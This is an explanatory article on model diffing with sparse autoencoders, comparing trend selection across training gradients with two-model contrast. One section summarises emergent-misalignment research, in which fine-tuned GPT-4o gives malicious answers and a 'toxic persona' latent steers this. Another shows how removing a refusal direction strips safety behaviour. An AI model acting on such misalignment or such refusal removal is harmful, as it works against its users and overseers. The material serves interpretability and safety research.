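# Selecting interpretable features by monotonic trends across a controlled training gradient

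## Two ways to find the features that training changed

Monotonic trend selection is a method for finding what fine-tuning changed inside a language model. A researcher trains a series of models that differ in one controlled variable, such as the share of a certain kind of data in the training set, and looks for internal features whose activity rises or falls steadily along the series. The more common method compares only two models, usually one from before fine-tuning and one from after, and picks the features that differ most. Both methods belong to model diffing, the study of how fine-tuning alters a model. Researchers are interested in model diffing partly for safety. Fine-tuning sometimes produces unintended harmful behaviour, and knowing which features changed gives developers a place to start investigating.

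### What researchers measure and change

A language model of the usual transformer design splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the *residual stream*. If $h^{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, the layer makes two additions:

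$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1})), \qquad h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell}))$$

Attention brings in information from other tokens, the MLP (a small neural network) processes each token separately, and LayerNorm rescales the vector before each of these steps. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, the vector at a middle layer contains much of what the model has computed up to that point.

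The single numbers in that vector seldom mean anything on their own. One explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than the vector has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and tolerating some overlap, which works as long as few features are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set out to recover those directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

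$$z(h) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z(h) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of mostly zeros. Here $\sigma$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original vector. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, training minimises $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large values in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

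Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*. It has a direction, one column of $W_{dec}$, which is the same for every text, and an activation, one entry of $z$, which changes from token to token. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that activates on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to continue with "s", as it would in "let's". Many latents have less clear roles. The dictionary also depends on the training run. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) treat this inconsistency as an obstacle to finding any canonical set of features. Latents are therefore the usual candidates for interpretable features, but a given latent may not be interpretable.

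*Fine-tuning* trains an existing base model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with the right answers. This changes the model's weights, so the same prompt then produces somewhat different vectors in the residual stream. To compare the versions, researchers can apply an SAE built for the base model to all of them unchanged, so that latent number 10007 refers to the same direction in each. The comparison makes sense only if the latent also keeps its meaning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) states, citing earlier work, that it usually does.

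Activations show that a latent moved, which leaves open whether the movement matters to what the model does. *Steering* is the usual test. While the model runs, the researcher adds the latent's direction to the residual stream, or subtracts it, and watches the output:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\alpha\,s\,\Phi_k$$

In this formula, $\Phi_k$ is the unit vector in the direction of latent $k$, $c$ is $+1$ to add the direction and $-1$ to subtract it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The factor $s$ is the average length of the residual vectors at that layer, and it puts $\alpha$ on a similar scale in different models. If the model answers more questions correctly with the change than without it, the direction has a causal effect on accuracy.

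### Why a selection rule is needed

*MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026), which introduced trend selection for SAE latents, used dictionaries of 32,768 latents each for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 65,536 for Mistral 7B. Almost any latent that activates will have a slightly different average activation after fine-tuning, so selecting every latent that changed would select nearly the whole dictionary.

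Large changes are much rarer. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* reports an experiment in which fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset changed mainly a small subset of latents. Setting the most-changed latents to zero made performance on mathematics problems fall quickly, while setting random latents to zero preserved most of the ability. The size of a change is therefore informative, and it is sensible to start with the largest changes. But a small subset of 32,768 latents can still be several hundred, and the ranking has no obvious cutoff.

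Steering every latent takes a lot of computation. Dimakopoulos and colleagues measured accuracy on a development set of 10,461 questions. Testing every Llama latent in both directions at just one strength would have taken 65,536 runs through those questions, or about 686 million answers. Researchers therefore need a rule for narrowing the dictionary first, and they will probably never test the latents it excludes.

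A high rank under a given rule also doesn't guarantee a strong effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ways of ranking features for steering and found that performance did not keep improving under any of them as more top-ranked features were added. Past a certain point, ineffective or harmful features outweighed the useful ones.

### The two rules in symbols

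Both rules start from the same measurement. Run the same $N$ prompts through a model $M$, and let $z_{k,i}(M)$ be the activation of latent $k$ on prompt $i$, averaged over the prompt's tokens. The latent's mean activation in that model is

$$m_k(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{k,i}(M)$$

*Two-state contrast* takes two models, $A$ and $B$, and computes the difference in means:

$$d_k = m_k(B) - m_k(A)$$

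This method keeps the latents whose $d_k$ is furthest from zero. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI that began this way, by selecting the latents whose activations differed most between a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning. The two states can also be two classes of input to a single model, such as true and false statements.

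*Trend selection* needs a training gradient: a series of models trained alike except for one variable, which takes increasing values $p_1 < p_2 < \dots < p_P$. (The word has nothing to do with the gradients of calculus.) Each value is a condition. Writing $m_k(p)$ for the mean activation in the model trained under condition $p$, the rule in its strictest form keeps latent $k$ only if

$$m_k(p_1) < m_k(p_2) < \dots < m_k(p_P) \quad\text{or}\quad m_k(p_1) > m_k(p_2) > \dots > m_k(p_P)$$

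and then ranks the survivors by their total change, $\Delta_k = m_k(p_P) - m_k(p_1)$. Dimakopoulos and colleagues use a softer version, with statistical tests that tolerate some disorder, and they repeat the whole selection on many resampled sets of prompts.

The total change $\Delta_k$ is the difference in means between the two ends of the series. If $A$ and $B$ are those two ends, both rules rank latents by the same number, and trend selection only adds a filter that removes some latents before the ranking. Any advantage of trend selection then depends on whether the filter removes the right latents.

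The table illustrates the method with four invented latents. The columns give the controlled data's share of the training set, and the entries are mean activations.

| Latent | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Erratic | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
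| Late jump | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.46 | +0.35 |
| Hump | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Comparing the 0% and 100% models ranks the erratic latent first, the late-jumping latent second and the steady latent third. Trend selection keeps only the steady latent. Neither method finds the hump-shaped latent, although it responds strongly to the variable.

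### The case for a steady response

A latent unrelated to the controlled variable will still have a higher mean in one of two models than in the other, because no two training runs end in quite the same place. Seven means can come in 5,040 different orders, only two of which rise or fall steadily, so an irrelevant latent whose means came in random order would pass the strict form of the rule about once in 2,520 times. The softer tests let more irrelevant latents through, and a large dictionary gives many chances for an accidental pass, but these tests are still much stricter than requiring only a difference between two models. Ranking by size gives contrast some protection, since most accidental differences are small. It gives less protection against latents that vary widely between runs, because a chance difference between the two models can be large enough to put them at the top of the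 list.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning also doesn't show what caused a latent to change. A latent near the top of the list may have responded to any part of the training, such as the format of the prompts, the topics, the style of the answers, or the amount of extra training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a related warning about features that researchers find by comparing texts.

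 That paper found that SAEs can favour simple correlates, which turn up alongside reasoning without being part of it.

In a training gradient, every model gets the same amount of training in the same format, so a latent that all the runs raise equally shows no trend and is not selected. Comparing only the two models at the ends of the gradient already provides most of this benefit, since subtraction cancels whatever they share. The models in between help test whether the latent changes with the amount of the variable, as testing several doses does in a drug trial. The late jump in the table could be an effect of the variable or an oddity of the last run, and comparing only the two end models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

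Even a perfect trend can't show whether a latent changed because of the variable or because of something that varies with it. Suppose the variable is the share of facts that are new to the model, and new facts tend to concern obscure people and places. A latent for obscurity would then rise as steadily as a latent for novelty.

### What the rule takes for granted

Trend selection works only when researchers can set the training variable at will. Dimakopoulos and colleagues give two ways to do this. Researchers can score each training example with the base model and sort the examples by score, or they can generate a synthetic dataset with a known composition. Both methods require another fine-tuning run for each condition. A researcher who has only a company's base model and its finished chat model cannot build the series of fine-tuned models, and can only use contrast.

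The method also assumes that the relevant features change gradually, and some may not. A behaviour that appears only once the training data passes a certain threshold could depend on a latent much like the late jump, and the filter would discard that latent. The filter can also discard a latent that reaches its full level at 10% and stays there. Averaging can hide a latent that rises on half of the prompts and falls on the other half, because its mean may be flat. A latent's absence from the final list is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

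### Where the method comes from

Dimitris Dimakopoulos, Shay Cohen and Ioannis Konstas, of the University of Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt University, released the MoRFI (Monotonic Relationship Feature Identification) paper in April 2026. They wanted to know why language models give more false answers after fine-tuning on facts the models had not already learned. They fine-tuned the three models on seven mixtures of questions and answers, with the share of unknown facts running from 0 to 100%, and varied the number of epochs (passes through the training data), so they could look for trends along both variables. For the share of unknown facts, the rule kept between 160 and 713 latents in each direction (rising or falling), which is 0.5 to 2.2% of the dictionary. Llama's two lists total 421 latents, so a first round of steering in both directions takes about 9 million answers instead of 686 million.

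The paper presents the method as applicable to any controlled variable that yields a sequence of model checkpoints or data conditions. The procedure is that general, because its tests use only the order of the conditions and no step requires the variable to be about facts. Its input is an array of activations with four axes (prompts, latents, mixtures and training lengths). But the paper's evidence covers only two variables, both from one experiment on one dataset, so it doesn't establish whether the selected latents would matter as much for another variable, such as the share of insecure code or of flattering answers.

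The peer-review site OpenReview lists the paper by Dimakopoulos and colleagues under COLM 2026, the Conference on Language Modeling. The paper links to no public code, but it includes pseudocode for selecting the latents, steering them and choosing a control group. It also gives the training settings and identifies the SAEs, all of which other researchers had already released. Another group could rebuild the method from these details, but it would have to repeat 35 fine-tuning runs for each model, not counting the ones that stopped early.

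## How two-state comparison selects features, and where it misleads

A two-state comparison can run the same prompts through two models, or two kinds of prompt through one model. Both forms have found latents that control behaviour, but they can also rank the wrong latents highest.

### Two models, the same prompts

The best-known example of the first form is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI work that Dupré la Tour and Mossing built on. Wang and colleagues studied how a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security holes, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with each set containing either insecure code or bad advice in one of eight domains, such as health, law or car maintenance. They asked each model 44 open-ended questions,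 including what it would do as ruler of the world. Models trained on bad answers became broadly misaligned, while models trained on good answers in the same domains did not.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and measured how much each latent's mean activation changed, averaged over nine misaligned models. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most and steered the original model with each one at the same fixed strength. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths, used the highest one that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, and ended up with ten latents.

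The strongest of the ten activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the set they examined. Several of the other latents relate to sarcasm.

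Wang and colleagues number each latent by its place in the original ranking, which runs from largest rise to smallest. The ten latents on the final list stood at places 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so steering only the top 30 would have found just one of them. Contrast helped greatly by narrowing the search to 0.05% of the dictionary, but within that group a larger rise was a poor guide to a larger effect.

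The ranking also depends on the prompts. When Wang and colleagues repeated it on samples of the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent dropped to 58th place and two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000.

They also created a training gradient by varying the share of bad data in a fixed total of 6,000 examples. The toxic persona latent rose as that share grew. It had already risen substantially at 5%, where the models still scored zero on misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A trend test would probably have kept this latent. The other latents that steer misalignment also changed smoothly, but some did not rise with the share of bad data, so a filter that required a rise would have removed them. One possible reason is that the original ranking relied mostly on models trained on obviously wrong advice,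 while the mixtures used insecure code and subtly wrong health advice. Obviously wrong advice tends to activate latents for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice a latent for understatement.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) separates the effect of bad advice from the effect of its subject by using a contrast that cancels shifts due only to the domain, as comparing a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on good medical advice would. In each domain, the method takes the 200 features that rise most and the 200 that fall most. The researchers then choose among them by hand, prioritising features that appear in several domains and features whose descriptions mention things like jailbreaks, harmful content or refusal. The manual step is practical, but it favours features that already look like an explanation.

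### What it means for a latent to rise

A latent's average activation can rise because it activates more strongly where it already did, or because it activates in new places. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning works in large part by changing when and how strongly existing features activate. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstructions were only 7 to 8% worse, so the SAEs still described the chat models fairly well. But on tokens where the base and chat models had clearly different vectors, only 10 to 50% of the features active in at least one model were active in both.

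In their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, they ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. The two top-64 lists had only five features in common. From each list they built an approximation of the direction that controls refusal. Removing the chat model's direction from the chat model cut its safety score on harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to about 0.7. Adding the chat model's direction made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the base model's direction. The same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts therefore selects mostly different features before and after fine-tuning, and only those selected after it were much use for controlling the chat model.

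Fine-tuning also changes many latents unrelated to its purpose. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The cosine similarity between the raw activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or above, where 1 means the same direction. The latent activations changed far more, with similarity falling as low as 0.557 in a late layer. Chopra found that some of the disrupted features were unrelated to any of the tasks, and this happened across different training objectives. Ranking features by how much they changed doesn't separate these side effects from the intended changes.

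### Two kinds of prompt, one model

The second form of contrast needs no fine-tuning. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model has an internal signal for recognising a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

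For each latent they then measured how often it was active on the last token of the name. The score for a "known" latent is

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names on which the latent is active at all. The score for an "unknown" latent is the same difference with the sign reversed. Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by its lowest score among the four. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. These are sensible additions to a plain contrast. A latent that responds only to foreign-looking city names may separate known cities from unknown ones, but it will do badly on basketball players.

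Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base model, then used them to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities, with ten random latents for comparison. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse nearly every time, and removing it from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the effects were weaker.

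They also found a plausible mechanism. Certain attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) normally retrieve facts from the entity's name. Adding the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. This is about as strong as evidence for a contrast-selected latent gets, because the signal holds across several categories, it changes behaviour, and some of the intermediate steps can be observed.

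### Traces of the training topic

When the training data covers only one topic, comparing two models may mainly reveal that topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens.

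Those differences reflected the training data. For the model trained on financial advice, the team translated them into the words "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the differences back while the model wrote made its output resemble the fine-tuning data. An agent based on GPT-5, given these results and five prompts to try on the models, identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. It did so in only 39% of cases without the results, even with 50 prompts.

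Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference between the two models' activations and replaced it with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as overfitting would imply. The result for the third was unclear.

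They worked with whole activation vectors, not SAE latents. But an SAE takes those same vectors as input, so topic latents should rise on unrelated prompts too. A researcher looking for the cause of reckless behaviour in the finance model could easily end up with a list of latents about the stock market. Averaging over nine models from different domains, as Wang and colleagues did, should weaken this effect, because no single topic is common to all nine.

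### Words that accompany the behaviour

Contrast between two kinds of text has a similar weakness. Text that contains reasoning also contains many phrases like "wait" and "let us consider", and a latent that responds only to those phrases will separate it from ordinary text very well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, an earlier version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to prefer such latents. They model an activation vector on reasoning text as

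$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, and it is spread at random over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Suppose the SAE's dictionary contains all these directions exactly. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ then shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue survives if $a$ is above the threshold, since all of it lies along one direction. The varied part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, so most of it disappears. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length that survives is at most

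$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $b=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, for example, this is about 5% of the varied part when it is spread over 100 directions and less than 0.01% over 400. Real SAEs are messier, and the paper offers the result as motivation for its experiments.

Ma and colleagues first compared reasoning text, such as worked solutions, with general web text, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each combination they picked the 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. When they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

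That range includes small effects ($d$ of 0.2 or more), and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by whichever way of inserting words worked best, which raises the rates. Even so, inserting just three stray words had a large effect ($d$ of 0.8 or more) on 23% to 66% of features across the 14 combinations the paper reports most fully.

They gave 248 of the features that had passed this test to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It guessed what each feature detected, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should still activate the feature, and rephrased real reasoning so that the feature should not activate. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is strict, since a feature that responds partly to reasoning and partly to style would also fail, and the paper allows that reasoning may be spread over many features. The result counts against the claim that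 any one of these features represents reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about whether they play some part in it.

A small steering experiment also did not support the candidates. Amplifying one of the top features in Gemma 3 12B left the model's score on a mathematics competition unchanged at 26.7%, and amplifying two others lowered it to 20% and 10%. All three interventions lowered its score on graduate-level science questions.

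### Activation and effect

A latent that represents the right thing may still be useless for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish what activates a feature from how the feature affects the output. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the chance of the model producing a token from the list after a neutral opening.

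Few features in Gemma 2 have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in an early layer activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it had no effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat the word "school" at high strength. A feature in a later layer, whose direction promotes the word "hair", has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

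Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The filter accounts for only part of this gain. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they scored 0.546 with the filter and 0.293 without it, while the AxBench paper had reported 0.191 for SAE steering. At layer 31, the filter raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470.

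This applies to contrast because a difference in means measures only activation. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* adds that a concept often splits into several similar features, which can steer about equally well even though a ranking may exclude some of them. The output score may be less helpful in the middle layers, where Arad and colleagues found that both scores tend to be low. Wang and colleagues and Dimakopoulos and colleagues searched those layers, so steering the candidates directly is probably still necessary there.

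### Which of these failures a gradient could fix

A training gradient is most useful against accidents of a single run, because the intermediate runs usually expose them. Repeating the two end conditions would also expose them, and for some purposes would work better. Suppose a researcher has seven runs to allocate and the latent's true response is a straight line. Three runs at 0% and four at 100% would estimate the total change with about 45% less variance than a line fitted through runs at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The spread-out runs, however, show the shape of the response, which repeated endpoints cannot do.

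A gradient also helps with the bias towards large changes, since a trend test ignores the size of each step. When Dimakopoulos and colleagues ranked latents by difference in means instead, the result overlapped only partly with their trend selection. There are also simpler corrections. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference in means by the spread, and Ferrando and colleagues counted how often a latent was active, ignoring how strongly.

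A gradient cannot filter out cues that grow along with the variable, such as the word "wait" when researchers raise the share of reasoning text. The experiments by Minder and colleagues include something close to a direct demonstration. They kept the narrow training data fixed and mixed in increasing amounts of ordinary text. In two of the three models the traces of the topic shrank consistently as the mixture became less narrow. Read in the other direction, the traces grew with the share of narrow data, so a trend filter would tend to keep topic latents. (In the third model, the traces fell to the baseline with the first small addition of ordinary text.)

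Training length has the same problem. In the late layer that Chopra measured, the similarity between old and new latent activations fell at every checkpoint for all three tasks that had several checkpoints. This overall decline doesn't prove that individual latents move steadily, but it suggests that many could show a trend just because training continued. This is partly why Dimakopoulos and colleagues focus on the share of unknown facts. They also argue that their models are less exposed to topic traces because the questions in every mixture cover many subjects. That protection comes from the choice of data, so it would also work for a two-model comparison.

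A gradient does nothing about the gap between activation and effect, since a trend is also a fact about activations.

### Where contrast is the better tool

Comparing two states takes much less work than building a training gradient. Wang and colleagues averaged over nine models, but they report that one misaligned model was enough to surface the most relevant latents consistently. That requires only one fine-tuning run plus the original model. Ferrando and colleagues needed no training runs, since the models and SAEs were already public. If steering will test the candidates anyway, a rough ranking may be good enough, as it was for finding the toxic persona latent among 2.1 million.

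Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy. They already knew which behaviour to look for, they had prompts that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the relevant latents were likely to be among those that changed most.

When only a base model and its chat version exist, a two-state comparison is the only option. The readable traces that Minder and colleagues found after narrow training should be less of a problem for this comparison, because they found few or none after broad chat training. But chat training changes format, tone, refusal and much else at once, and comparing the two models cannot separate these changes.

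## Building the training gradient

In the MoRFI paper, Dimakopoulos and colleagues built their training gradient on an existing experiment. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of new facts in a fine-tuning dataset and measured how accurately the resulting models answered questions. Dimakopoulos and colleagues repeated this with three open models and also recorded what happened inside them.

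### Sorting facts into known and unknown

The facts come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions, such as "Where is Benedict located?", built from Wikidata entries. The training pool has 81,700 questions about 12 relations, or kinds of fact, including birthplaces, spouses, capitals and music labels.

To find out which facts a base model already knows, the researchers ask it every question many times. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so each prompt starts with four solved examples of the same relation. The researchers use ten different sets of examples. With each set, the model gives one greedy answer, always taking the likeliest next token (temperature $T=0$), and 16 answers that involve some chance ($T=0.5$). This gives two scores:

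$$P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = \frac{\text{correct greedy answers}}{10}, \qquad P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0) = \frac{\text{correct sampled answers}}{10 \times 16}$$

A fact is Unknown if both scores are zero, meaning none of the 170 answers was right. Every other fact is Known. Gekhman and colleagues also divide the Known facts into HighlyKnown (all ten greedy answers right), MaybeKnown (some greedy answers right) and WeaklyKnown (only sampled answers right). Labelling the whole pool takes about 13.9 million answers per model. The share of Unknown facts is 33% for Llama, 38% for Gemma and 39% for Mistral.

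The labels are somewhat noisy but seem mostly accurate. One lucky guess in 170 tries makes a fact Known, while a correct answer in different words counts as wrong because the test requires an exact match. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong. They also tested fine-tuned models on Unknown facts that were not in the training data, and the models got at most 3.2% of them right.

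Unknown facts may still be stored in the model, though. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall, and find that many errors previously attributed to missing knowledge are failures of recall. In their data, the largest current models have stored nearly all the facts. Smaller models store fewer, so many of Llama 8B's Unknown facts may be missing. But the MoRFI gradient strictly varies the share of facts that the model can't produce when asked.

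### Seven datasets and 42 models

For each base model, Dimakopoulos and colleagues made seven equal-sized datasets, in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% of the facts are Unknown. The labels depend on the model, so Llama's datasets differ from Gemma's.

The size follows from a rule that Gekhman and colleagues devised. For each relation, they counted the examples in the smallest of the four knowledge categories, then added up these counts to get 6,142. A dataset of that size let them change the share of Unknown facts without changing the mix of relations. The MoRFI paper reports totals from the same calculation of 6,402 for Llama, 5,917 for Gemma and 5,777 for Mistral, which suggests that the mix was held constant there too.

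This precaution matters because Gemma fails to produce 57% of the birthplaces but only 6% of the answers to "Which country is [E] located in?" With facts drawn at random, three relations about countries and capitals would have made up about 41% of Gemma's Known facts and 6% of its Unknown facts. A latent for countries could then have fallen steadily along the gradient for reasons unrelated to new knowledge.

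Training updates all of the model's weights. For each base model, the researchers used the same learning rate on all seven datasets, chosen so that every model would converge within 50 epochs. On each dataset, they did separate runs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs, plus an early-stopped run that ended where accuracy on the development questions peaked, always before the tenth epoch. This produced 42 fine-tuned models per base model.

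All of these models then process the same development questions, and their SAE activations at the middle layer go into the array that the trend tests use. The recordings cover every token except the opening marker, so they include the instruction, the question and the answer. Both the questions and the answers must be identical in every condition, because otherwise a latent's activation could rise just because the text had changed. Averaging over all these tokens may dilute a signal that appears only on the name of the person or place. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this by reading only the last token of the name.

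### How unknown facts affect accuracy

Gekhman and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. The training and test questions don't overlap, so the model can't learn the test answers during fine-tuning. Lower test accuracy therefore means that the model is making worse use of what it already knew.

They found that accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, and that it fell further with longer training. A simple linear formula describes most of the variation ($R^2 = 0.86$):

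$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the shares of the whole dataset made up of Known and Unknown facts that the model has learned to answer during training. A fully trained model has learned all of them, so $K = 1-U$ and the formula becomes $44.2 - 15.6\,U$. It predicts 44.2% accuracy with no Unknown facts and 28.6% with only Unknown facts. The all-Unknown model scored 25.8%, which is 2.8 points below the prediction.

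In a dataset of fixed size, adding Unknown facts also means removing Known ones, and either change could explain a drop in performance. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on the same datasets with the Unknown facts removed. After full training, the models with Unknown facts did worse than those without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. At the early-stopping point there was almost no difference, because the models had learned most of the Known facts but few of the Unknown ones. The percentage of Unknown facts in a dataset therefore overstates how much an early-stopped model has learned from them.

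The MoRFI paper reports that, for all three of its models, the all-Known version was more accurate on the development questions than the all-Unknown version. Accuracy was 33.3% versus 17.8% for Llama, 36.0% versus 19.1% for Gemma, and 31.9% versus 15.7% for Mistral.

### Why new facts damage old ones

One explanation for why fine-tuning on new facts encourages hallucinations is that a model that has to answer questions beyond its knowledge learns to guess. Another is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things.

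In one experiment, researchers taught a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which countries a set of invented places belong to. Some of the names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After a million new facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real facts outside the training set had dropped by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was never more than 4 points.

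Kaplan and colleagues then built their own training gradient by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. This gave them four sets of 10,000 facts. In the base model, the average cosine similarity between the invented places and real cities was 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71 for the four sets. The losses after fine-tuning rose with similarity and were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

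They explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a vector $k$ and each answer a vector $u$. A training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\delta = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the two places have similar vectors. A random identifier has much less overlap with Milan, so it does little harm.

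The random identifiers don't rule out the behavioural explanation. They look so unlike names that a model could learn to guess only when it sees one, and a habit of guessing could spread more easily between names that look alike. Gekhman and colleagues favour the behavioural explanation because accuracy also fell on relations absent from the training data, by up to 6 points, versus up to 14 on trained ones. Either process could produce latents that rise with the Unknown share, and a trend test can't distinguish a latent involved in guessing from one involved in damaged recall.

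### What else changes with the share

The datasets have the same size and question format, and probably the same mix of relations, but those with a larger share of Unknown facts also contain more obscure people and places. The base model is also less confident about Unknown facts, and their typical answers may differ from those of Known facts. A model that often guesses "United States of America" will get some questions right by luck, so common answers should be more frequent among Known facts.

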